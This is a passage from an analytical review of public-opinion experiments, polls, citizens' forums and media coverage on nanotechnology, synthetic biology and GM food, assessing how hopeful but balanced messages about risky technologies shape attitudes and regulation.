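| Hierarchical communitarians | 53% | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 54% | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 53% | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

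Egalitarian communitarians were the most favourable of the four types without the information, but much less favourable than hierarchical individualists with it. Kahan and colleagues conclude that even a little balanced information is enough for people to work out which position suits their values. Liberals also averaged higher than conservatives without the information (2.78 against 2.66) but lower with it (2.62 against 2.71).

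The authors call this strong confirmation of their theory, which seems generous. A difference of 0.16 is equivalent to about one person in six moving a single step on the scale. The 350 readers were also split among four types, with fewer than 90 in each on average. And the pattern follows the divide between individualists and communitarians much more closely than the one between hierarchical and egalitarian people. Both communitarian types were more negative after reading, and the difference between hierarchical and egalitarian people passed only a loose test of statistical significance.

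Another problem is that the question asked people to compare benefits with risks, so it can't separate the two. Individualists might have read about the faster computers and cheaper energy and decided that the benefits were larger than they had thought, while remaining just as concerned about the risks. The groups would then have split over the benefits rather than the danger.

Kahan and colleagues expected a more opinionated text to divide people further. Balanced optimism offers a hopeful verdict, which is more opinionated than a list, so by their reasoning it might divide an audience more than their own paragraphs did. They didn't test this, and a verdict that most people found convincing could just as well bring their views closer together.

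### The familiarity hypothesis

Before these experiments, some researchers expected public support for nanotechnology to grow as people heard more about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the version in Nature Nanotechnology, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis". The hypothesis came from polls in which the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it much more than everyone else did. Among people in Kahan's survey who read only the brief description, 81 percent of those who had previously heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard little or nothing.

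If the hypothesis were right, a company that wanted public support would only need to give people accurate information. Kahan thought this interpretation of the polls confused cause and effect. He said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are keen on technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do. Their enthusiasm would then explain both their knowledge and their favourable opinion.

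He and his colleagues had clever evidence for this. People who were familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have reassured them about all of those. Familiarity also varied with demographics and values. In the team's statistical model, someone who was African American but otherwise average had a 10 percent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 63 percent for a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualistic values.

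The experiment tested more directly whether information makes people favourable to nanotechnology. Reading the two paragraphs did not bring people who knew little about it closer to the views of those who knew more. On the same four-point scale, people with little prior knowledge averaged 2.51 without the paragraphs and 2.50 with them, while the more knowledgeable groups remained far more positive.

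This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but reading 140 words is unlike the way people usually become familiar with a technology. An enthusiast may have spent years reading articles that were mostly about nanotechnology's promise. Flagg describes a 2004 telephone survey of 706 Americans in which people who followed science news were more supportive of nanotechnology, while factual knowledge made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds. This could be because supporters chose to read science news, or because its tone won readers over, since tone can influence a reader who forgets the facts.

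The same survey suggests that information is less welcome to people who are already afraid. Knowledge was more weakly associated with support among people who were worried about nanotechnology than among people who were not. Because this finding is correlational, it can't show what would happen if a writer explained the technology to an anxious audience.

In Kahan's survey too, among people who read only the brief description, feelings about nanotechnology predicted views of its risks and benefits better than knowledge, politics, education or values did. Adding feelings to the statistical model raised the share of the variation it explained from 18 to 29 percent. This fits the affect heuristic, but it doesn't show that the feelings came first, because people who have decided that a technology is dangerous also tend to feel bad about it.

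### Experts, uses and admitted risks

People usually know who is making an argument about technology. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested how this affects people's views in a second experiment, with some 1,600 American adults. According to Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, people who read arguments about nanotechnology's risks and benefits without a named source again interpreted them in line with their values. Others read the same arguments attributed to fictional policy experts. They tended to agree with whichever expert seemed to share their values, regardless of the position that expert took.

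Divisions shrank when people saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate. Kahan and Rejeski think people then have to consider the arguments because they can no longer rely on the speaker's identity. The second study also partly supports the split found in the first, but the same team ran both, so it is weaker evidence than a replication by other researchers.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of a balanced-optimism message from its wording alone. An individualist might accept a hopeful conclusion from a business founder but reject the same words from an environmental campaigner. The experiment showed this for arguments for and against the technology. The effect is less certain for a speaker who concedes a danger and then offers reassurance, because the concession might make the speaker look less like a member of either camp.

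In a third experiment, the team gave people the same balanced information but changed which use of nanotechnology they had in mind. When the use was consumer goods, people with pro-commerce, individualistic values saw greater benefits, and egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it was monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The researchers also tried a use they hoped would please everybody, in which companies made money by cleaning up the environment, but the groups still disagreed.

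The most surprising result was that people who read that nanotechnology could help protect against frightening threats, such as arsenic in drinking water or attacks with biological weapons, judged nanotechnology itself to be riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that thinking about the threats made people anxious, and that this anxiety spread to the technology and crowded out the message that it could make them safer.

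A feeling can therefore spread in a direction the writer doesn't want. Praising AI for detecting cancer might make readers feel good about AI, or it might just make them think about cancer. However, Kahan's participants read texts in which nanotechnology was the remedy for a danger that came from elsewhere, whereas balanced optimism is about managing the dangers of the technology itself. The experiment is a reason to doubt that mentioning safety always reassures people, but it doesn't measure the effect of proposing safety tests.

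Admitting a technology's own risks had a more encouraging effect in a later national survey by Cobb and colleagues, according to a press release from NC State, Cobb's university. The survey was about using nanotechnology in medicine and to enhance people's bodies. Among people who had already heard of nanotechnology, support was higher when they learned about risks as well as benefits. Mentioning the risks slightly lowered support among people who had never heard of nanotechnology.

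People who knew something about nanotechnology may have expected to hear about risks and trusted an account that included them. That would support the view that balance adds credibility. But if this explanation is right, the credibility increased support for the technology. That doesn't mean people took the risks more seriously, and they may have taken them less seriously if they assumed that anyone willing to discuss the problems had them under control.

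### Opposing arguments outside the polling station

Nanotechnology was so unfamiliar that results about it may not carry over to subjects on which people have already made up their minds. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied both how people form opinions and what happens once they have them in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011). On election day in 2008, they surveyed 621 people who had just voted, asking about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon used in electronics and energy.

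Some voters read no argument about a technology, while others read a favourable frame, an unfavourable one or both. For nanotubes, the favourable frame was about the cost and availability of energy, and the unfavourable one was about unknown effects on health. Druckman and Bolsen added a research finding to some of the frames. The favourable finding was that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells, and the unfavourable one was that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes had reacted as mice do to asbestos.

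One-sided frames moved people's support in the expected direction, and opposing frames largely cancelled each other out, as the weighted-sum model of attitudes predicts for frames of similar strength. More surprisingly, adding a research finding to a frame did not make it much more persuasive. People who had just left a polling station may have needed only to hear nanotubes linked to health. The finding about mice gave them a reason to worry, but many could probably have imagined one themselves.

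Druckman and Bolsen later contacted some of the voters again and showed them further evidence. By then, many had formed an opinion of the technologies, which affected how they judged the evidence. Supporters found favourable evidence more convincing than unfavourable evidence, and opponents did the reverse. Both groups also tended to treat neutral evidence as supporting their side.

Kahan's team described the same kind of bias, but their participants disagreed because of values they had held for years, while Druckman and Bolsen's voters could be biased by an opinion they had formed very recently, possibly under the influence of a single paragraph. First impressions of a technology may therefore matter more than an experiment that measures opinion only once can show. A hopeful article might barely change what its readers think that day, yet lead them to interpret the next ambiguous report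 as good news.

The mixed texts in this study presented competing frames without resolving them. A voter who read about energy and health did not read that anyone could make nanotubes safe. The cancelling-out gives a rough idea of what to expect from an even-handed message and a useful starting point for thinking about a hopeful one. If the two sides leave people about where they began, even a fairly weak conclusion might shift their views. Druckman and Bolsen measured support for using the technologies, so their results don't show how much such a conclusion would change support for regulation.

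### Synthetic biology

Research on synthetic biology is less helpful because much of it is about who objects to the technology and why. Gregory Mandel, Donald Braman and Dan Kahan found in *Cultural Cognition and Synthetic Biology Risk Perceptions* (2008) that hierarchical, conservative and highly religious Americans were the most concerned about synthetic biology. These groups usually worry least about environmental risks, and the hierarchical individualists among them were the most receptive to the benefits in the nanotechnology experiment.

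The reversal makes it risky to apply predictions about one technology to another. It is consistent with the idea that values shape people's reactions, because creating new forms of life can offend religious and traditional beliefs in a way that better sunscreen can't. But it also shows that the idea is flexible. A researcher who knew only that a technology was new and possibly dangerous could not have predicted which groups would fear it without first learning what it meant to each group.

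Nick Dragojlovic and Edna Einsiedel took up a related objection, that synthetic biology is unnatural, in *Framing Synthetic Biology* (2013). Their experiment was about the evolutionary distance between the organisms whose DNA scientists combine, meaning how distantly related they are. Putting a gene from one yeast into another may bother people less than putting in a gene from an animal, even if both are equally safe.

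Safety tests would not answer the objection that a modified organism is unnatural, even if they showed it was harmless. Someone who objects on those grounds could accept everything in a message about managing the dangers and still oppose the technology. An experiment with questions only about safety would not detect this limit on balanced optimism. Neither study compared an even-handed message with a hopeful one.

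### From worry to rules

The nanotechnology research has the same gap. Cobb's question about business leaders comes fairly close to measuring support for oversight. Kahan and colleagues also came close, but they asked whether people trusted the federal government to protect the public from environmental and technological risks. Among people who read only the brief description, those who trusted the government more saw nanotechnology as less risky.

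Balanced optimism may depend on trust in government. The claim that a danger can be managed should reassure people only if they have some confidence in whoever will manage it. Someone who thinks regulators are incompetent could find "governments can handle this" the most worrying part of the message. However, the survey found only a small relationship between trust and lower concern, and it might not be causal. People who are generally relaxed about technology may also be relaxed about government.

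Researchers sometimes assumed that public worry leads to regulation without testing whether it does. Kahan and colleagues opened their 2007 paper with Berkeley, California, which in December 2006 became the first place in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city required facilities to report how they would handle nanoparticles safely, though its officials had very little information and had begun their inquiry by asking what a nanoparticle was. Kahan's team suspected that Berkeley acted quickly because so many of its residents were egalitarian and communitarian, and they expected less enthusiasm for regulation in more individualistic places.

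Their experiment supports part of that story, since communitarians were more negative about nanotechnology after reading about it. But they did not ask whether those people wanted rules, or whether the individualists wanted fewer of them. Polls from the period suggest the answer was not obvious. According to Flagg, about three-quarters of Canadians supported nanotechnology after hearing what it was and what it could do. About three-quarters also thought that it needed more government regulation and that voluntary measures would not be enough. If both figures are right, at least half of Canadians held both views.

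## Surveys and public debates that informed people and asked again

Researchers can ask people what they think of a technology, tell them about its benefits and risks, and then ask the same people again, instead of comparing two groups. Pollsters did this with nanotechnology and synthetic biology from 2006 onwards, and a survey at a Harvard event on AI later used the same method. Public debates and citizens' forums are longer and looser versions of it.

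The evidence is weaker than the common reading of these results suggests, both for the claim that people grow warier as they learn more and for the claim that they ask for conditions rather than a ban. Asking people again after informing them shows how opinion moves, but without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of answering the same question twice. Someone who first says "not sure" may feel a minute later that she ought to have a view. The polls also used even-handed messages, and the debates exposed people to many competing arguments, so neither tested the effect of a hopeful conclusion.

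### The Hart polls

Between 2006 and 2013, the polling firm Hart Research Associates conducted telephone surveys, usually of about 1,000 American adults, for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. Without first defining the technology, interviewers asked whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, the risks would outweigh the benefits, or the two would be about equal. They then read out a definition, a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, and repeated the question. For synthetic biology, they alternated the order of the two paragraphs, according to Maynard (2010) in *What do people think about synthetic biology?*

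The nanotechnology statement covered much the same benefits and risks as the two paragraphs in Kahan's experiment, from stain-resistant clothing to invisible monitoring devices. Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) prints the statement in full.

The synthetic biology statement appears in Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008). The benefits it listed were new treatments for cancer and other diseases, cheaper medicines, cleaner energy and microbes that break down pollution. It described the risks as "not known", but included concerns that man-made organisms might behave unexpectedly, harm the environment or "be used as weapons". It ended with moral questions about creating artificial life.

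Hart Research Associates repeated the synthetic biology questions in *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009) and *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013). The table gives percentages before and after the statement.

| Poll | Not sure | Benefits outweigh risks | Risks outweigh benefits | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, 2006 | 43 → 7 | 15 → 26 | 7 → 18 | 35 → 49 |
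| Nanotechnology, 2007 | 51 → 11 | 18 → 30 | 6 → 22 | 25 → 37 |
| Nanotechnology, 2008 | 48 → 9 | 20 → 30 | 7 → 23 | 25 → 38 |
| Synthetic biology, 2008 | 34 → 8 | 21 → 28 | 16 → 35 | 29 → 29 |
| Synthetic biology, 2009 | 31 → 6 | 18 → 25 | 19 → 35 | 32 → 34 |
| Synthetic biology, 2013 | 27 → 5 | 18 → 24 | 15 → 33 | 40 → 38 |

The "not sure" figures for 2006 are the share left over after the other three answers. Hart's first report that year swapped the "risks outweigh" and "about equal" figures, so older accounts may greatly overstate how many people saw mainly risks.

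Opinion on both technologies shifted toward risk after the statement. In 2008, people who saw mainly benefits in nanotechnology still outnumbered those who saw mainly risks, by 30 percent to 23 percent. For synthetic biology, a small lead for benefits became a lead for risks.

These figures could have come about without anyone changing their mind. In the 2008 nanotechnology poll, the undecided share fell by 39 points, and the other three answers rose by 10, 16 and 13 points, which add up to 39. For synthetic biology that year, the undecided share fell by 26 points, while "risks outweigh" gained 19 and "benefits outweigh" gained 7. Some people probably did switch sides, but the change looks mostly like people forming a first opinion rather than growing warier.

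It is also unclear how much the list of risks contributed. In the randomised test by Kahan and colleagues, about 60 percent of people with an opinion favoured nanotechnology's benefits, whether or not they had read such a list. The figure was similar in Hart's 2008 survey, where 57 percent of those who picked a side after the statement chose benefits. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a definition and a second chance to answer might have been enough to cause much of the change in answers.

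The most obvious explanations for the synthetic biology results are the weapons and moral questions mentioned in the statement. Cobb's experiment suggests that specific dangers have more influence than vague ones, and the dangers described here were more frightening than anything in the nanotechnology statement. The subject itself may also have mattered. Before hearing any information, 28 percent of respondents in 2008 described synthetic biology with words like "man-made", "artificial" or "not natural". Among evangelicals, the share who saw mainly risks rose from 18 to 44 percent. The polls don't show whether people reacted to the technology or to the statement about it.

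People who had never heard of a technology moved furthest towards seeing mainly risks. In the 2008 nanotechnology poll, the share of them who saw mainly risks rose from 5 to 29 percent, compared with 8 to 16 percent among people who had heard a lot. Kahan's team reanalysed the 2006 data and found that significant differences between Republicans and Democrats emerged after the statement, a division that the overall shift does not show.

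An even-handed message may read as balanced optimism to one person and as a warning to another, because some people draw a conclusion that the message left out. In a 2008 focus group in Baltimore, one woman who had read about synthetic biology's benefits and risks compared it to mobile phones, computers, electricity and cars, which she thought had also frightened people at first. Gates made similar comparisons for AI. Another woman in the group noticed how often the text used "might" and worried that side effects could take 20 or 30 years to appear.

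### What people wanted from regulators

In 2009, two-thirds of Hart's respondents agreed that the federal government should regulate synthetic biology research. Agreement was 68 percent among those who thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 62 percent among those who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits. This small difference runs against the idea that people want rules only when a technology worries them. The interviewers had just said that scientists might create a synthetic organism within months, which could have raised agreement in both groups.

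Support was lower when respondents had to choose between federal regulation and voluntary guidelines written jointly by industry and government. Respondents preferred federal regulation by 52 percent to 36 in 2010, but by only 45 to 43 in 2013. The share who saw mainly risks after the statement was almost the same in 2013 as in 2009, so falling concern probably doesn't explain the narrower margin. Party loyalty may have mattered more. Live Science's *One-Third of Americans Back Ban on Synthetic Biology* reports that Republicans were almost evenly divided in 2010, with 42 percent for regulation and 44 percent for guidelines. By 2013 they preferred guidelines by 56 percent to 32.

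Many people wanted regulation from a government they didn't trust. In 2013, only a third of respondents had much confidence in the federal government to maximize the benefits of new technologies and minimize the risks. Among those with little confidence, 38 percent still preferred federal regulation, compared with 59 percent of those with more confidence.

The same polls provide the main numerical support for the idea that people prefer conditions to bans. In 2013, 61 percent wanted synthetic biology to "move forward" with more research into its effects, while 34 percent wanted a ban on research "until we better understand its implications and risks". The 2010 result was nearly identical. But both options were conditional, so respondents could not choose to go ahead without more safety research or to ban the work permanently. Maynard also objected that the second option made little sense,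 because researchers can't study the safety of something that doesn't exist.

Despite the overall majority, opinion on the ban was also sharply split. According to slides from Hart Research Associates, 61 percent of people who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits wanted the ban, compared with 12 percent of those who thought the reverse. Concern seems much more closely tied to support for stopping a technology than for regulating it.

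In 2009, after hearing an argument on each side, 65 percent of people who had said the risks and benefits of synthetic biology were "about equal" wanted to encourage the development of fuels made with it. So did 52 percent of all respondents, although only 25 percent had said that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a six-week public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. About 20,000 people attended open meetings, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires at meetings and online.

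Anyone could take part, so people with strong opinions were the most likely to. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect a broad cross-section of the population. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and keeping diaries, and then met again. They filled in the questionnaire at the start of each meeting.

The self-selected participants favoured a ban on GM crops more often than they set conditions for accepting them. The Independent reports that 54 percent of those who returned the open questionnaires never wanted the crops in Britain. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, reports that 18 percent would accept them only if there were no risk of cross-contamination, and 13 percent wanted more research first. The recruited groups also opposed growing the crops soon, but according to the Open University's *Achieving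 public dialogue*, they favoured delay over abandoning the technology.

Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) summarised the debate as showing that opposition grew stronger the more people chose to learn. An open questionnaire that people fill in once can't show that, because the strongest opponents may have read the most. The evidence of change comes from the 77 recruits, who over the two weeks became more worried about risks, particularly long-term effects on health, but also more convinced of some benefits, notably in medicine.

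The evaluators also commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people straight after the debate. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts overall opposition to GM food in that survey at 36 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 54 percent who never wanted the crops grown, but the evaluators concluded that the debate had probably overstated outright opposition.

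Many more people supported oversight. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 79 percent of the same sample agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food, and 85 percent thought that people didn't know enough about its long-term effects on health. At least 43 percent must have wanted independent regulators without opposing GM food. They might well have agreed that the dangers were manageable but doubted that the government should manage them.

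### Citizens' forums and their organisers

Smaller forums give recruited people more time with the subject and usually ask them for recommendations. In 2005, researchers gave groups in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane balanced briefings on nanotechnology and the agencies that might regulate it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), participants welcomed the possible benefits but worried about the lack of research on long-term effects, and they wanted government and companies to be able to manage the risks.

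The National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008 brought together 74 people at six American sites to discuss using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. After background reading and meetings in person and online, they were less certain that the benefits would exceed the risks, and they doubted that existing regulation was effective. But they also wanted the government to guarantee access to enhancements that ordinary people couldn't afford, which suggests they didn't want to stop the technology.

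The UK Synthetic Biology Dialogue, which reported in 2010, held workshops with 160 members of the public. Participants broadly supported synthetic biology, with conditions, and wanted scientists to explain why they were doing the work and how they knew they were right.

These results fit the common reading better than GM Nation? does, but the organisers may be part of the reason. Two public research councils that fund synthetic biology ran the British dialogue. Anja Bauer and Alexander Bogner found in 2020 that organisers' framing shapes dialogues on synthetic biology. Participants who are asked how society should govern a technology will tend to propose safeguards, but they might answer differently if asked whether anyone should develop it at all.

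A meeting about how to manage a technology's dangers starts from the assumption that people can manage them, which is also the conclusion of a balanced-optimism message. Participants who end up endorsing the technology with safeguards may therefore be partly agreeing with that assumption. Their endorsement would be modest evidence that people can accept the assumption and still demand oversight. It wouldn't show that the assumption increased those demands, because no similar group met under a different one.

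To avoid imposing an agenda, the organisers of GM Nation? first held eight workshops with members of the public who were not active on the issue, and used the participants' concerns to design the debate. This gave people more say in the questions but did not address who came to the meetings.

### Three years of steady opinion

Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, studied whether opinions last, which a forum can't show. In 2007 they recruited 76 people in South Carolina from business groups, churches, an environmental group and elsewhere. They interviewed the participants at length, gave them a neutral definition of nanotechnology and surveyed them four times over almost three years. Only 34 people completed all four surveys.

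The views of those 34 participants changed little. On five-point scales, their average rating of nanotechnology's benefits went from 3.85 to 3.99, of its risks from 2.98 to 3.16, and of the importance of regulating it from 3.93 to 4.13. None of these changes was statistically significant. Participants consistently rated the importance of regulation higher than the risks, so they didn't need to see a large danger to want rules.

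The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed modest changes. Those who stayed to the end also tended to be richer and better educated than those who left, and the first interview may have helped them settle on a view. They reported getting little further information about nanotechnology, and news coverage of it contained little conflict. The panel is therefore better evidence that opinions last when little challenges them than that they would withstand a persuasive article.

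Priest and Greenhalgh had expected nanotechnology to become more controversial. When it didn't, they warned that it might be an "attenuated" risk, one that people underestimate because institutions are slow and the media are uninterested. Evidence was accumulating that some nanomaterials could harm health and the environment, but regulators who felt no public pressure might think they had no mandate to act. The panel members rated regulation as important each time a researcher asked about it, but regulators feel little pressure from opinions that people express only when asked.

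## News coverage and regulation of the three earlier technologies

Hopeful news coverage of genetically modified food can't by itself have determined how strictly governments regulated it. American and British newspapers were both fairly friendly to the technology at first. By the end of 1999, about 60 percent of the food in American grocery stores contained genetically modified ingredients, while European governments had stopped approving new varieties.

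Researchers who analysed this coverage mostly recorded how positive it was or which frames it used. They did not separate out articles that acknowledged dangers but called them manageable, so their findings are about favourable coverage in general. A few official reports on nanotechnology and synthetic biology are much closer examples of balanced optimism.

### American rules came before American attention

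The main American rules for GM food date from 1986, when the Reagan administration issued its Coordinated Framework for biotechnology. Officials decided that existing laws were sufficient and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics rather than by how scientists had made it. Following the same logic, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that companies could sell GM food without its prior approval. In 1994 it cleared the Flavr Savr tomato without requiring a label.

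*Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) analysed coverage of biotechnology in the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999. Drawing on that work, *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes early American coverage as sparse and positive. Nisbet and Huge think this coverage contributed to the favourable rules of the 1980s, more because it was sparse than because it was positive. With few reporters watching, scientists, companies and federal agencies could keep the decisions among themselves.

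Nisbet and Huge coded all 767 articles they found on plant biotechnology in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1978 to 2004. They scored each of nine frames 0 if it was absent from an article, 1 if it was present and 2 if it was the main focus. Technical frames dominated the coverage. Policy background averaged 1.48 in articles from 1980 to 1987, and markets and economic competition peaked at 1.21 from 1995 to 1997, when investors were excited about the seed company Monsanto. Ethics averaged only 0.02 in the earliest period and never rose above 0.38.

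One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that optimistic stories made the public complacent. Scientific uncertainty, which included unknown risks to health and the environment, averaged 1.17 from 1980 to 1987, its highest score in any period. The government therefore adopted its permissive framework when the few articles on the subject regularly raised doubts. The score is an imperfect measure of warnings, because the coders also counted articles that dismissed critics' claims as bad science. But the small number of articles matters more, because coverage that few people see can't do much to calm them. The two newspapers together published 26 articles in 1986 and 31 in 1987, then fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s.

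In 2000, environmental groups found that taco shells contained traces of StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Kraft recalled the shells, other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and StarLink's developer faced losses estimated at $100 million. Plant biotechnology received more coverage that year than ever before, but the two newspapers still published only 155 articles on it, compared with more than 1,000 on the presidential election. Despite the extra coverage, public concern barely changed, and Nisbet and Huge describe the regulatory changes as incremental at most.

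Despite their low concern, most Americans supported some oversight. According to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a 2001 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, 81 percent of respondents to a Time magazine poll in January 1999 supported mandatory labels on GM food. In August of that year, only 33 percent of Americans knew that supermarkets were already selling it, and people who don't know they are eating a product are unlikely to write to Congress about it.

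In July 2016, 17 years after that poll, Congress passed a national law requiring companies to disclose GM ingredients. The law overrode state labelling rules, including one that had taken effect in Vermont earlier that month, and let companies disclose the ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Compliance became mandatory in 2022. The law does not require new safety tests.

### Europe's change of course

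In 1990, well before European newspapers turned hostile, the European Community took a different approach by adopting a directive that regulated GM organisms because of how scientists had made them. Anyone who wanted to test one outdoors had to submit an environmental risk assessment, and a member state could provisionally restrict an approved product if it had good reason to think the product was dangerous.

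American and European public opinion also differed early on. In a 1995 survey, 21 percent of Americans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 39 percent of people in Britain, 57 percent in Germany and 85 percent in Sweden. These figures predate the events that people usually blame for Europe's opposition.

Britain is the most useful comparison with the United States because its coverage was also favourable at first. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, describe coverage of biotechnology from 1973 to 1996 as generally fairly positive. Shoppers accepted a GM tomato paste, and most people thought that the benefits of GM food slightly outweighed the risks. Marks (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, finds a similar pattern in earlier research on farm biotechnology, with coverage that was positive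 at first and more negative in the late 1990s.

Two events in 1996 changed the situation in Britain. In March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In the autumn, American exporters began shipping mixed GM and ordinary soya beans to Europe. Shoppers who had been able to choose a labelled GM tomato paste would now eat GM ingredients without knowing it. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of British people who strongly opposed GM food rose from 29 to 40 percent.

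Coverage of GM food peaked in February 1999, after about 20 scientists publicly supported a researcher who said GM potatoes had harmed rats. It was the lead story in the national press and on television for more than a week. Several newspapers openly campaigned against GM food, and political correspondents wrote about a third of the news articles, far more than science correspondents did. By the end of 1999, public opinion had moved from cautious approval to sceptical disapproval, most food companies had retreated from GM ingredients, and the government had tightened many of its rules.

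Durant and Lindsey found that 13 percent of the articles on GM food in the first half of 1999 also mentioned BSE or related terms, and as many as 25 percent did before the story took off. They say this strongly confirms that the BSE crisis helped to bring on the debate. It shows that journalists connected the two subjects, but not what readers would have thought without BSE. Durant and Lindsey are more cautious about the role of the press, arguing that newspapers campaigned because editors sensed that readers were already worried, and that the campaigns then increased the worry.

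Optimistic messages about GM food were available throughout the controversy. In January 1999, a House of Lords committee reported that the benefits of GM food greatly outweighed the risks, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, defended GM food in the Daily Telegraph at the height of the controversy. Monsanto had spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France in 1998. The British advertisements made the case for GM food but also gave readers contact details for critics such as Greenpeace. During the campaign, the share of British consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44 to 51 percent. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* says the campaign backfired, but opposition was already growing, so the campaign may just have failed to stop it.

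From 1998 the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops, although it never formally banned them. The United States challenged this moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU introduced stricter rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues had by then documented widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe and more favourable views of medical biotechnology.

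The EU has since relaxed its position for some crops. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes a regulation of 17 June 2026 on plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit DNA at a chosen point. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will follow a simplified procedure. Those with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot use the simplified procedure, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

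For the simpler plants, the EU has come close to the principle American officials adopted in 1986, which is to judge a plant by its final genetic make-up. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Jessica Polfjärd, justified the change by citing competitiveness, food security and lower pesticide use. The law resembles balanced optimism in that it is meant to bring benefits while keeping safeguards for the riskier cases. It loosened existing oversight, but a country with no rules could have used the same argument to introduce some.

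### Nanotechnology without a scandal

American politicians promoted nanotechnology before most people had heard of it. President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act funded research and, as Priest and Greenhalgh note, provided for public input into policy, but it did not set safety rules for products.

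Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein reported in 2005 that American news coverage of nanotechnology had been mostly favourable and had stressed scientific progress and economic promise. Coverage was also sparse. Nisbet and Huge counted 33 articles on nanotechnology in the New York Times and the Washington Post in 2000, about a fifth as many as on plant biotechnology. Specific information about risks was slow to reach the news.

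Public opinion in the Hart polls leaned the same way. More than 80 percent of the South Carolina panel that Priest and Greenhalgh followed initially thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and about two-thirds wanted active controls by government and the market to prevent side effects.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, is a clear example of balanced optimism with specific remedies. The academies expected substantial benefits, thought that most nanotechnology posed no new risks and rejected a moratorium. But they were concerned about nanoparticles that are not fixed inside a material. They recommended that regulators treat substances in this form as new chemicals, that an independent scientific committee check them before companies put them in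 consumer products, and that labels list them.

Some of the Royal Society's recommendations later became law in the EU for certain products. The EU's cosmetics regulation of 2009 requires companies to notify the European Commission before selling most products that contain nanomaterials. Since July 2013, ingredient lists have had to show the word "nano" in brackets after each nanomaterial. The Royal Society is hard to credit for these rules, because five years and many other reports separated its report from the regulation. But the report's hopeful conclusion evidently did not prevent the labelling it recommended.

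American rules were weaker and came more slowly. Kahan and colleagues recount that Berkeley began the inquiry that led to its 2006 ordinance after the University of California proposed a research laboratory, and that an advisory commission then warned that nanoparticles might penetrate skin and lung tissue. Nothing in their account suggests that residents had demanded action. Nationally, the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary reporting programme from 2008 and did not require companies to report on nanoscale chemicals until 2017.

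### Synthetic biology and "prudent vigilance"

Most newspaper readers learned of synthetic biology through a single announcement in May 2010, when the biologist Craig Venter and his team reported that they had built a bacterial genome from chemicals and used it to take over a living cell. President Barack Obama immediately asked his bioethics commission to study the benefits and risks.

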